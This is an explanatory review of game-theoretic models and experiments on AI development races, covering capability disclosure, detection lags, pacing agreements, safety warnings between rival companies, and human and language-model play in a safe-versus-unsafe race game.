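Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of disclosure with Cold War cases. In one case, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest disclosure might have prevented the race.

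The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had a different effect because it revealed that the race was close. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite program, but he did after the launch, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons program secret and avoided setting off a race with its rivals.

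These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they are weak tests of the model. The researchers chose them to illustrate it, and the missile race was mostly about building more weapons, not making a new technology safe. A false belief also cannot explain the whole American buildup, because the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead but kept building, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

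### Mistaking a large lead for a small one

In these models, a developer that can't see its rival's capability still knows the true odds and allows for them, whereas real developers can be confident and wrong about the odds.

In an invented example using Armstrong and colleagues' model with *e* = 1, the leader is 0.8 ahead, but a misleading benchmark convinces it that its lead is only 0.2. It cuts its safety level from 80% to 20%, which raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%. The cut gains it nothing, because it would have won without it.

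The opposite mistake, overestimating a lead, can make this race either safer or more dangerous, depending on what the laggard knows. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, thinks it is 0.8 ahead and chooses 80% safety. If the laggard expected the leader to know the true gap, it will have taken no precautions, which is its equilibrium choice at this level of enmity. It then wins, and disaster is certain. If the laggard noticed the leader's mistake, it can win with a safety level just under 60%, so the risk is slightly over 40%, about half what it would be if both knew the true gap.

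### Laggards that still have a chance

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger known gap never makes the race more dangerous, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that it can. They model two countries that gain knowledge over time and know each other's progress. In each period, a country can wait, or it can deploy a technology and try to win. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

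A laggard that deploys immediately has to use technology it barely understands. If it catches up before deploying, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. This lowers the overall risk only if the laggard would otherwise have deployed immediately, which it does only when enmity is strong and its technology has a real chance of winning. Otherwise it waits, and a gap is safer than a tie. Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the other risks, a gap is more dangerous than a tie exactly when enmity multiplied by a measure of how well the laggard's existing technology works exceeds a threshold.

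Their analogy is a running race. Runners who are neck and neck don't cheat if they are likely to get caught, and runners far behind give up. Runners slightly behind the leaders have the most to gain from a shortcut.

Stafford and colleagues' result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because the laggard in their model can deploy something dangerous before the leader is ready. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard loses whenever the leader sets its safety level correctly, and a loser can't cause a disaster. An AI company might likewise release a model with too little testing if it learns it is a few months behind, but might turn to another market if it learns the gap is three years.

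In a laboratory experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players who knew each other's positions made the greatest average effort when they were tied. This gives some support to the idea that close races are the most intense, but Stafford and colleagues' model concerns recklessness, which is different from effort.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, neither country deploys anything while there is a gap between them if each use of the most powerful version has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance to just under 17%, both deploy that version immediately. Further safety improvements reduce the total risk. What developers believe about the danger of their technology can therefore matter as much as what they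 believe about their rivals.

Greater enmity never makes the race safer in any of these models, whatever the competitors know. Bova and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by having developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half to causes that its rivals value as much as winning themselves, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. A leader with a gap of 0.2 would then raise its safety level from 20% to 40%. Bova and colleagues also find that developers would rarely want to withdraw from such an agreement after learning one another's capabilities.

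### Laggards that do not know they are behind

News about a rival also affects how hard a developer works. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study a contest between two competitors who must complete two stages in order. Neither can see the other's progress or knows whether the first stage is possible. The organizer decides when to reveal that someone has completed the first stage.

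When a rival announces that it has completed a stage, a laggard learns that it is behind, which gives it less reason to continue (the competition effect). It also learns that the goal is achievable, which gives it more reason to continue (the encouragement effect). If everyone already knows the goal is achievable, only the competition effect remains, and a laggard that doesn't know it is behind may work harder than one that does. Secrecy doesn't sustain the laggard's effort forever, because as time passes without success, it increasingly suspects that its rival has already completed the stage.

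An invented example shows how strong encouragement can be. A developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a breakthrough is possible. If it is possible, the developer's work has a 10% chance per month of producing it, as a continuous rate. After a year without success, the developer's own results imply a probability of

0.5*e*^(−1.2) / (0.5*e*^(−1.2) + 0.5) = 23%

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity. If a rival then announces the breakthrough, the probability jumps to 100%. The developer then works harder or gives up, depending on how much of the prize is still available.

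The rumor about the Millennium problems seems to have encouraged OpenAI more than it discouraged it, since OpenAI went to work on the problems that were still open.

Bimpikis and colleagues want to maximize effort because they are designing contests for useful inventions, and their model doesn't include disasters. If extra effort in an AI race reduces safety, a disclosure policy that works well for an ordinary innovation contest could be a bad one for AI.

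### How long the race will last

Developers also have to guess how far away the finish line is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of *W* rounds. Developers earn a modest benefit *b* in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize *B*. Unsafe developers move faster than safe ones by a factor *v* and avoid the cost of precautions, but with probability *p* they suffer a disaster and lose everything. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing best, so they don't need to work out an equilibrium.

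In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the ordinary benefits, so speed matters most. Two safe developers share the prize over *W* rounds and earn *B*/2*W* each per round. Two unsafe ones finish *v* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so they earn (1 − *p*)*vB*/2*W*. Both are better off being safe if

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

For safe behavior to spread through copying, the risk has to be higher than that, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. The condition is

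*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk lies between them, everyone would do better if all developers acted safely, but unsafe behavior still takes over.

In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, so developers' payoffs come mainly from what they earn in each round. With *B* = 10,000 and *b* = 4, the prize is worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds but only 0.01 per round in a race of a million. Safe behavior usually wins in long races if the risk of disaster or of getting caught is high enough. When both risks are fairly low, Han and colleagues find that developers may be more cautious than is best for society, because faster innovation would bring larger benefits.

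Disagreement about milestones affects this choice. A developer that thinks AGI is a year away sees itself in the short race, while one that thinks it is 20 years away sees itself in the long one. Han and colleagues mention that talk about how close AGI is could change how developers behave, but leave this for later work.

### Where contested benchmarks fit in

Contested benchmarks make it harder to tell how far apart developers are. If the developers recognize this, their position resembles the private-information case, because each one knows its own models much better than its rivals'. This uncertainty then makes a very decisive race safer and a less decisive one more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' results.

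If they don't recognize it, they can make the kind of mistake described above. Saturation makes the more harmful version more likely, because scores near the maximum make a large lead look small, as the easy questions did on the CritPt physics problems. A leader that believes a rival's inflated scores also underestimates its lead. A leader that compares its unreleased model with its rival's public one overestimates its lead.

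Measures of progress can also change how decisive developers think a lead is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses nearly the same formula as Emery-Xu and colleagues but divides the leader's advantage by σ, the level of technological uncertainty. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning if σ is 0.5, and 99% if σ is 0.02. A developer that sees the top of the leaderboard change every few weeks might conclude that small leads matter little. One that sees AI solve famous problems and expects it to automate AI research soon might conclude that a small lead could decide the race. The gap between two companies could be the same in both cases, but the second belief gives them more reason to cut corners on safety.

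Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could increase risk. They also suggest that a competitor might cut corners just because it thinks its rival considers the race decisive. A developer that publishes a dramatic result to impress investors could therefore unintentionally persuade its rivals that they must hurry.

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning, a race is more decisive when the new technology is a larger or refined version of an existing one, and less decisive when it depends on finding new ideas. Frontier AI involves both. AI companies are also in several contests at once, and some may be more decisive than others. In the market for today's models, several companies can do well, so disclosing every company's position would probably reduce risk. In a race to build AI that improves itself, a narrow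 lead might be decisive and the loser might have a great deal to fear, so the same disclosure could be dangerous.

### Assumptions that fail for today's developers

The public-information case requires developers to know each other's current capabilities, which they don't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag, the time it takes for those capabilities to appear in a released product. Under that assumption, even perfect tests of public models would show only a rival's past capabilities.

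Many of the models also have only two competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal players but acknowledges that the real one may include private companies and smaller countries. Extra competitors could matter a lot, given how much the risk rises in Armstrong and colleagues' model when there are five teams instead of two.

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. both treat each competitor's capability as fixed before the race starts. But an AI company can raise its capability during the race by attracting money and staff, and a reputation for being ahead helps it attract both. By affecting reputations, benchmark scores can therefore change the capability gaps they are meant to measure.

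Both of these models also assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let some countries mind a disaster less than others. The more careful country lowers its own safety level when it faces a less careful rival. If AI companies behave the same way, a cautious company needs to know how capable its rivals are and also how much they mind a disaster, which no benchmark measures.

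The assumption furthest from reality is probably that developers know how much safety work slows them down and what it achieves. In a preprint of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues call it restrictive to assume that safety research slows a competitor in direct proportion and has known effects. They add that competitors who dislike risk will invest less in safety if they are unsure what it achieves. An AI company can't choose a 20% risk of disaster over an 80% one, because nobody can yet calculate how much another month of testing reduces the risk, though the company has a much better idea of the sales it would lose in that month.

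## Can developers slow down together when they cannot see each other's progress?

Two developers that would both rather stop can keep racing until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels slowly, or if each doubts that the other would follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show this in *Racing to Ruin*, using a game in which developers respond to each other over time. Most models in the previous section leave out these responses because each developer chooses its precautions only once.

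At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" to slow down.

### When both can see a stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two developers start with equally advanced technology and improve it at the same speed until each stops for good. A developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either is still developing, a disaster that would end both developers' profits forever can occur at a known hazard rate λ (the chance per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet). The risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built with no further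 risk of disaster.

Continuing for a moment slightly raises all of a developer's future profit but also puts all of it at risk. So if its rival has stopped, a developer gains from continuing as long as its profit growth rate exceeds the hazard rate. If its profit grows at a rate of 50% a year, it will accept a hazard rate of up to 0.5 a year, which means a 39% chance of disaster within a year.

If each developer sees at once when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point at which a developer level with its rival would no longer gain from continuing alone. Once both reach that point, if one stops, the other has no reason to continue and stops too. Each can therefore end the race by stopping, and both prefer that to going on. The technology still always advances at least as far as a monopolist would take it.

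A disaster can be very likely by the time developers reach the ceiling. Suppose a developer's own progress makes the prize it competes for grow at 30% a year, while the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at 40% a year. If the two developers always split the market evenly, both stop after about a year, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22%. If a one-year lead instead brings 73% of the market, a developer that progresses also gains customers from its rival. The ceiling then moves to three and a half years, and the chance of a disaster by that time is 78%. For these values, developers continue until the ceiling in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate.

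These developers count only their own lost profits. If they also minded the harm to everyone else, they would stop sooner.

### When news of a stop arrives late

The detection lag is the time before a developer learns that its rival has stopped. To show its effect, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example with a constant hazard rate of λ = 1. If the unit of time is a year, this means a 63% chance of a disaster in each year of racing. A developer's profit grows at rate α = 0.5 with its own progress and shrinks at rate β = 0.25 with its rival's, and future profits lose value at rate *r* = 0.1.

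| What happens | Value to a developer | In years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never notices | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A developer that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly its rival notices. This is better than racing forever if the average detection lag is shorter than

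(λ − α + β)/(*r*α),

which is 15 years in the example. Such a long lag is tolerable only because racing is so bad. With a 15-year average lag, there is a 6% chance that the news arrives before a disaster does, and the reward for a joint stop is large enough to make that gamble worthwhile.

If the lag is longer than this, endless racing can be an equilibrium. Each developer expects the other to continue, and neither gains from stopping because its rival would probably not notice in time. Endless racing makes disaster certain, but it is the worst equilibrium, and there are others in which both developers stop.

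With a shorter lag, every equilibrium in the example ends in a stop, but each developer would like to stop second. The second to stop keeps improving its technology until it learns that the other has stopped, and it keeps that advantage afterwards. So each has a reason to hold out, hoping the other stops first. The advantage is worth roughly (α + β)/(*r*ω), where 1/ω is the average lag, and each year of joint delay lowers a developer's payoff by about (λ − α + β)/*r*. With the numbers above and a lag of one month, the advantage is about equal to the loss from one month of joint delay. Holding out for much longer than the lag therefore makes little sense, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

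### How much trust a stop requires

The results so far assume that each developer knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then add a chance that the rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. A rational company would behave the same way if it thought the danger was negligible or if its government forbade it to pause.

In this game, trust is the probability that a rival is willing to stop. Either one developer can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on a known date without waiting for proof. With the numbers above and an average detection lag of two years, the outcome depends on trust as follows.

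| Trust | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both developers always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both possible |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is possible, and two willing developers rarely race forever |

At 50% trust, the chance that two willing developers race forever is at most 4.4% in any equilibrium. In the middle range, neither developer would stop first, but each will stop on the agreed date if it expects the other to.

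Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also undermines an agreement to stop on a set date. A developer can always break such an agreement by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. If detection is slow, this is a bad idea, because a disaster may well happen during the wait. With faster detection, waiting adds little risk, so each developer waits for the other and neither stops.

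Suppose trust is 8.3%. If the average lag is longer than 2.3 years, the developers can stop together on an agreed date. If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, no equilibrium includes a stop. If it is below seven months, developers get news quickly enough for one of them to stop first. In this example, an inspection system that cut the lag from three years to one would therefore make a disaster certain, while one that cut it to three months would help.

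The required trust is so low only because racing is dangerous. With a six-month lag, a developer needs 8% trust to stop first if the hazard rate is 1, but 19% if it is 0.6. If the hazard rate stays below α, no amount of trust is enough, because each developer would keep going even after its rival stopped.

In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) concludes from the paper that a slowdown would need both shared information about AI development and tools to verify that information, as in nuclear arms control. His conclusion fits the paper's results when verification is fast or trust is already high, but at moderate trust, slow verification could be worse than none.

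Companies have had at least one chance to follow a rival's example. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that wanted to stop second might respond this way, but so would one that sincerely thought its safeguards were good enough. The episode is also a poor test of the theory because OpenAI slowed a release, which it could reverse at any time, and did not stop development. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that their ceiling no longer holds if developers can resume. Threats to resume could then either prolong the race or support an earlier stop.

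### Pacing instead of stopping

Most calls for a slowdown are for something less drastic than a permanent stop. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all voiced support for Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyzes when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a government forcing them.

Each developer's speed can vary between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the more capable developer stays at or below the level that safety research can handle, which Fudenberg and Koh call the safety threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard rate is λ, and a pause removes the danger only once safety research has caught up.

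Suppose two developers are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and λ is the same at every distance above it. If both pace, moving forward at speed *g*, their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β) and there is no danger. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β, but a disaster could end them. In years of current profit, the two choices are worth

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

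Pacing is at least as good when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development (*g* = 0.5) and α − β = 0.1, pacing is worth at least as much to the developers as racing when the hazard rate is at least 0.05 (about a 5% chance of disaster a year). With *r* = 0.2, pacing and racing are both worth 6.7 years of profit at a hazard rate of 0.05. At a hazard rate of 0.1, pacing is still worth 6.7 years, but racing is worth only 5.

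This condition compares only futures in which both developers do the same thing, so it is not the full condition for equilibrium. When both slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is spared some of its rival's, so the net loss depends on α − β. A developer that slows down alone gets no such offset, so its loss is larger and depends on the whole of α. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium as long as λ is no higher than (1 − *g*)α.

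If α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, this upper limit is 0.15. Below a hazard rate of 0.05, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Between 0.05 and 0.15, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other. Above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a developer in the lead would slow down even if its rival never did. The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so the more a rival's progress hurts a developer, the wider the range in which both can get stuck in a race they would like to leave.

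If the danger increases with distance above the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive. Faster safety research also helps. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the limits for a constant hazard from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how far above the threshold the developers start. If both are already above it, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and they face the danger the whole time. With the numbers above and a hazard rate of 0.1, a pause is worthwhile for both if it would last less than 2.3 years. If it would last longer, both would rather keep racing, even if each could be sure that the other would pause. Developers who race from the threshold reach that point in only 2.3 years, so an agreement that would have worked early on can become impossible later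 even if trust never declines.

### Models that rivals cannot see

All this assumes that each developer can see the other's capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also covers a deployment lag of length *L*, which lets a developer race in secret until it releases its new models. When its rival notices and starts racing too, the first developer has a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With an eight-month lag and *g* = 0.5, that lead equals four months of development at full speed.

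At intermediate hazard rates, the developers can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. Putting the same invented numbers (α = 0.3, β = 0.2, *r* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5) into the paper's formulas gives these limits:

| Hazard rate per year | Longest deployment lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.055 | 4 months |
| 0.06 | 8 months |
| 0.1 | 4 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

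The lag matters most when the developers gain only slightly from pacing. At a hazard rate of 0.1, they could tolerate a far longer lag than AI companies have had between finishing a model and releasing it. Even where pacing can last, joint racing is also an equilibrium outcome at every lag, because a developer that is level with its rival can't hold back the frontier by slowing down alone.

Several developments in 2026 show how much companies keep in-house. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release it. Anthropic said the model was one of many exploratory versions and a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in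 the year. The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was more powerful than Astra, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Public leaderboards do not rank these models. Rivals learn of them from proofs, company reports and leaks, which reveal that a stronger model exists but give little idea of how strong it is overall. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an outside evaluator such as METR could track internal research and so shorten the lag. (A later section discusses proposals for outside testing.)

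The delay before rivals can test a new model could also grow. Mills reported on November 24 that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many employees thought the companies could not release them safely. Keeping a dangerous model in-house would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would also prevent rivals from testing the model to judge the company's progress, which could make it harder for the companies to slow down together.

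A serious weakness of the deployment-lag result is its assumption that profit and danger come only from released models. Mills attributes some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, to unreleased models, and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In *Racing to Ruin*, danger comes from development, which is more realistic. Companies also benefit from a hidden model before they sell it, as Anthropic did when it used Model 2 to write code. If internal use speeds up research, racing in secret brings a larger advantage than the formula implies.

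### Warnings that rivals discount

A company that sees signs of danger could try to persuade its rivals to slow down by sharing the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) explains why they might not believe it. In its model, each of two companies has a private warning system and decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a warning makes the other company slow down, the company that gave it gains an advantage. Each company therefore has a motive to exaggerate, and even an honest warning can look like manipulation.

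If a company discloses only its most alarming evidence, its warning sounds more serious, but a rival that suspects selection will trust it less. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. But reproducing the finding may require a similarly advanced model, and companies with similarly advanced models compete most intensely. Companies can also get stuck in a "hysteresis trap", in which each fears losing its place in the race and so sets the level of risk at which it would act too high. Compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

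Rivals do question each other's warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it gave defenders access before the general public. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a different problem. Even a rival that fully believes the warning may speed up to catch the company that issued it, because evidence of a dangerous capability also suggests that the company has made progress.

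Suppose, in an invented example, that 60% of the companies that find evidence of danger are also close to a breakthrough. After a verified warning, a rival gains from speeding up only if it puts the chance of a breakthrough at 50% or more. A company values getting a warning out at 2 units, because defenders can then reduce the danger. If a rival speeds up, the company loses 2 units if it is close to a breakthrough and 1 if it is not. The effort of preparing a warning, in the same units, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10.

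In equilibrium, 10% of the advanced companies and 15% of the others issue a warning, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. The advanced companies stay silent more often because they have more to lose. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so few advanced companies would issue one that a warning would be too weak a sign of a breakthrough to justify speeding up.

Now suppose a government adds a reward that makes a warning worth 3 units. Advanced companies then warn about 15% of their dangerous findings and the others about 22.5%, and the rival speeds up after 75% of warnings instead of 50%. The chance that a dangerous finding leads to both a warning and a faster rival rises from 6% to 13.5%. A regulator that looked only at the warnings would see more of them, all accurate and half still from advanced companies, and could miss that the rival was speeding up more often.

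Warnings can still do more good than harm. Ding proves that if a company's only reason to issue a warning is to prevent an accident that it would suffer too, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even after allowing for faster rivals, because the company wouldn't otherwise accept the drawbacks of issuing them. This can fail when outsiders reward warnings, because a company may then issue one for the money. There is also no proof that the Mythos warning sped up OpenAI. Shortly after the warning, OpenAI expanded its own program for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but it had run that program since February. Anthropic also published benchmark results with its warning, so a rival didn't have to infer its progress from the danger.

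A real accident would be harder to dismiss as marketing, but it might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that even a limited disaster would change little in a race where the winner takes nearly everything, unless it led to new liability rules or an agreement to share the gains. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's games, by contrast, developers that believe the danger is greater usually become more willing to slow down. The results differ because of what a loser keeps, since a developer that would still have a profitable business in second place has more to protect from a disaster than one that expects to be left with nothing.

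### More rivals, unknown danger, no single scale

Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more than two developers, as long as each can see when any other stops. But with more rivals, it is harder to trust that all of them will stop. If a developer is 90% sure that each of four rivals will stop, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four will. Some people also treat one rival as certain to continue. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios.

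A rival that keeps going is a smaller problem if it is behind. In *Racing to Ruin*, the developers stay level until one of them stops, so the game can't represent a company that is three months behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does include laggards. In its model, the laggard is supposed to race while the leader slows down, and cooperation fails only if the laggard keeps racing after it catches up. Evidence that Chinese companies are developing as fast as they can is therefore not evidence that they would refuse to slow down at the frontier.

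Both games also assume that everyone knows the hazard rate. In the pacing example, a company that estimates it at 0.03 would race and one that estimates it at 0.2 would pace, even if they had the same technology and aims. Better information about rivals would not settle that disagreement.

The stopping point also depends on whether the danger ends when development does. If the danger persists, the developers in *Racing to Ruin* stop when their profit growth falls to λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the hazard rate and λ′ is how fast it is rising. Suppose profit grows at 30% a year, *r* is 0.1 and the hazard rate rises by 0.1 a year. At a hazard rate of 0.1, the threshold is 50%, so the developers stop. At a hazard rate of 0.4, the threshold is 20%, so they continue. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because developers that already face severe danger have less future profit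 to protect. If the danger does persist, convincing companies that AI is already very dangerous could prolong the race.

The pacing game treats each developer's capability as a single number that its rival eventually observes exactly. Of the game's assumptions, the single measure is the furthest from how AI companies compare themselves. At intermediate hazard rates, the rule that sustains pacing despite a deployment lag requires a developer to race permanently once it sees any departure from the agreed pace. But real scores move when a tester changes the harness or the mix of tasks. Suppose that each quarter there is a 5% chance that such a change makes a company that is pacing look as if it is racing. If two companies watch each other and these errors are independent, the chance of getting through three years without a false alarm is 29%.

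Companies could ignore small departures from an agreed pace, but that would let each of them race a little without punishment. They would also have to agree on how fast safety research is advancing, which has no accepted measure. Two companies could each believe that they were keeping to a safe pace and the other was not.

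## How do people and organisations act when they believe they are behind?

People who believe they are behind tend to take bigger risks if they think they can still catch up, and to ease off if they think they can't. Governments have also sped up to close gaps that didn't exist. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games, sport and the Cold War, so it is a better guide to how people react in general than to how AI companies do.

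### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and told them they represented companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

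Only the winner (or each player in a tie) risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. For a race of nine rounds, the expected length, these rules give the following average earnings in points.

| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
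|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One plays Unsafe once, against a rival who never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, both players do much better if both always play Safe than if both always play Unsafe. But a player who makes a single Unsafe move takes the whole prize from a rival who never makes one, leaving the rival with about 9 points. In terms of the earlier models, this race is perfectly decisive, because a lead of half a step is worth as much as a lead of five steps.

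Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and the predictions failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no such effect.

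The researchers later added the 10% version, in which Unsafe play rose to 64%. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The comparison is less reliable than it looks because they ran the three versions at different times with different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69% of them in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

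The claim in the paper's title rests on exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. These analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest result is that participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the simpler models, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that means choosing Unsafe about 70% of the time.

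The evidence about race position is much weaker. In the two fullest models, players who were further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe after a round in which both players had been Safe. This effect was barely statistically significant in the model that accounted for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). In the simpler models, the estimate had the opposite sign but was not significant.

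The effect of position also depended on what had happened in the previous round. The table below shows how being one step further ahead would change a 50% chance of playing Unsafe, based on the summed coefficients of the model that produced the significant result.

| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 54% |
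| Both Unsafe | 55% |

Players who were further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe if they had just played Safe, but more likely to if they had just played Unsafe. The title "Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development" claims too much. "Rivals copy each other's unsafe moves" would describe the data better, though even that would be only an association. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, each move depends on the whole history of the race, so their regressions can't isolate the effect of one round on the next.

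Two features of the game make position especially hard to interpret. People who often play Unsafe tend to get ahead, so comparing leaders with laggards partly means comparing bold people with cautious ones. In addition, a player who is certain to lose can't suffer a setback and earns 1.4 points more from each Unsafe move than from a Safe one, which is a reason to choose Unsafe even without any fear of falling behind. An experimenter could address the first problem by starting randomly chosen players a step behind, and the second by exposing losers to setbacks too.

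### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time, but their choices varied far more from person to person than most of the models' choices did from run to run.

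A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the distance between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano did. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead, which fits the idea that players who are behind take more risks. When its instructions described a risk-seeking executive, the pattern reversed, and it played Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the pattern reversed because playing Unsafe often puts a model in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

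They also repeated the regression on the human data and got almost exactly the same coefficients. This confirms the original calculation, but it is not a second experiment, and the doubts about race position remain.

A model can produce plausible moves without being able to work out their effects. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for the seven main models, which may do better on it. Even if they do, the main models' results are a poor guide to how people at AI companies behave, because a change of wording can move a model from one end of the range of results to the other.

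### Gambling and giving up

Being behind can give a company reason to gamble. Suppose it trails by three points on some measure and can choose either a reliable project that adds two points or a risky one with a one-in-five chance of adding four. Only the risky project can put it in front. If it trails by ten points, neither project can, so it may as well not spend the money.

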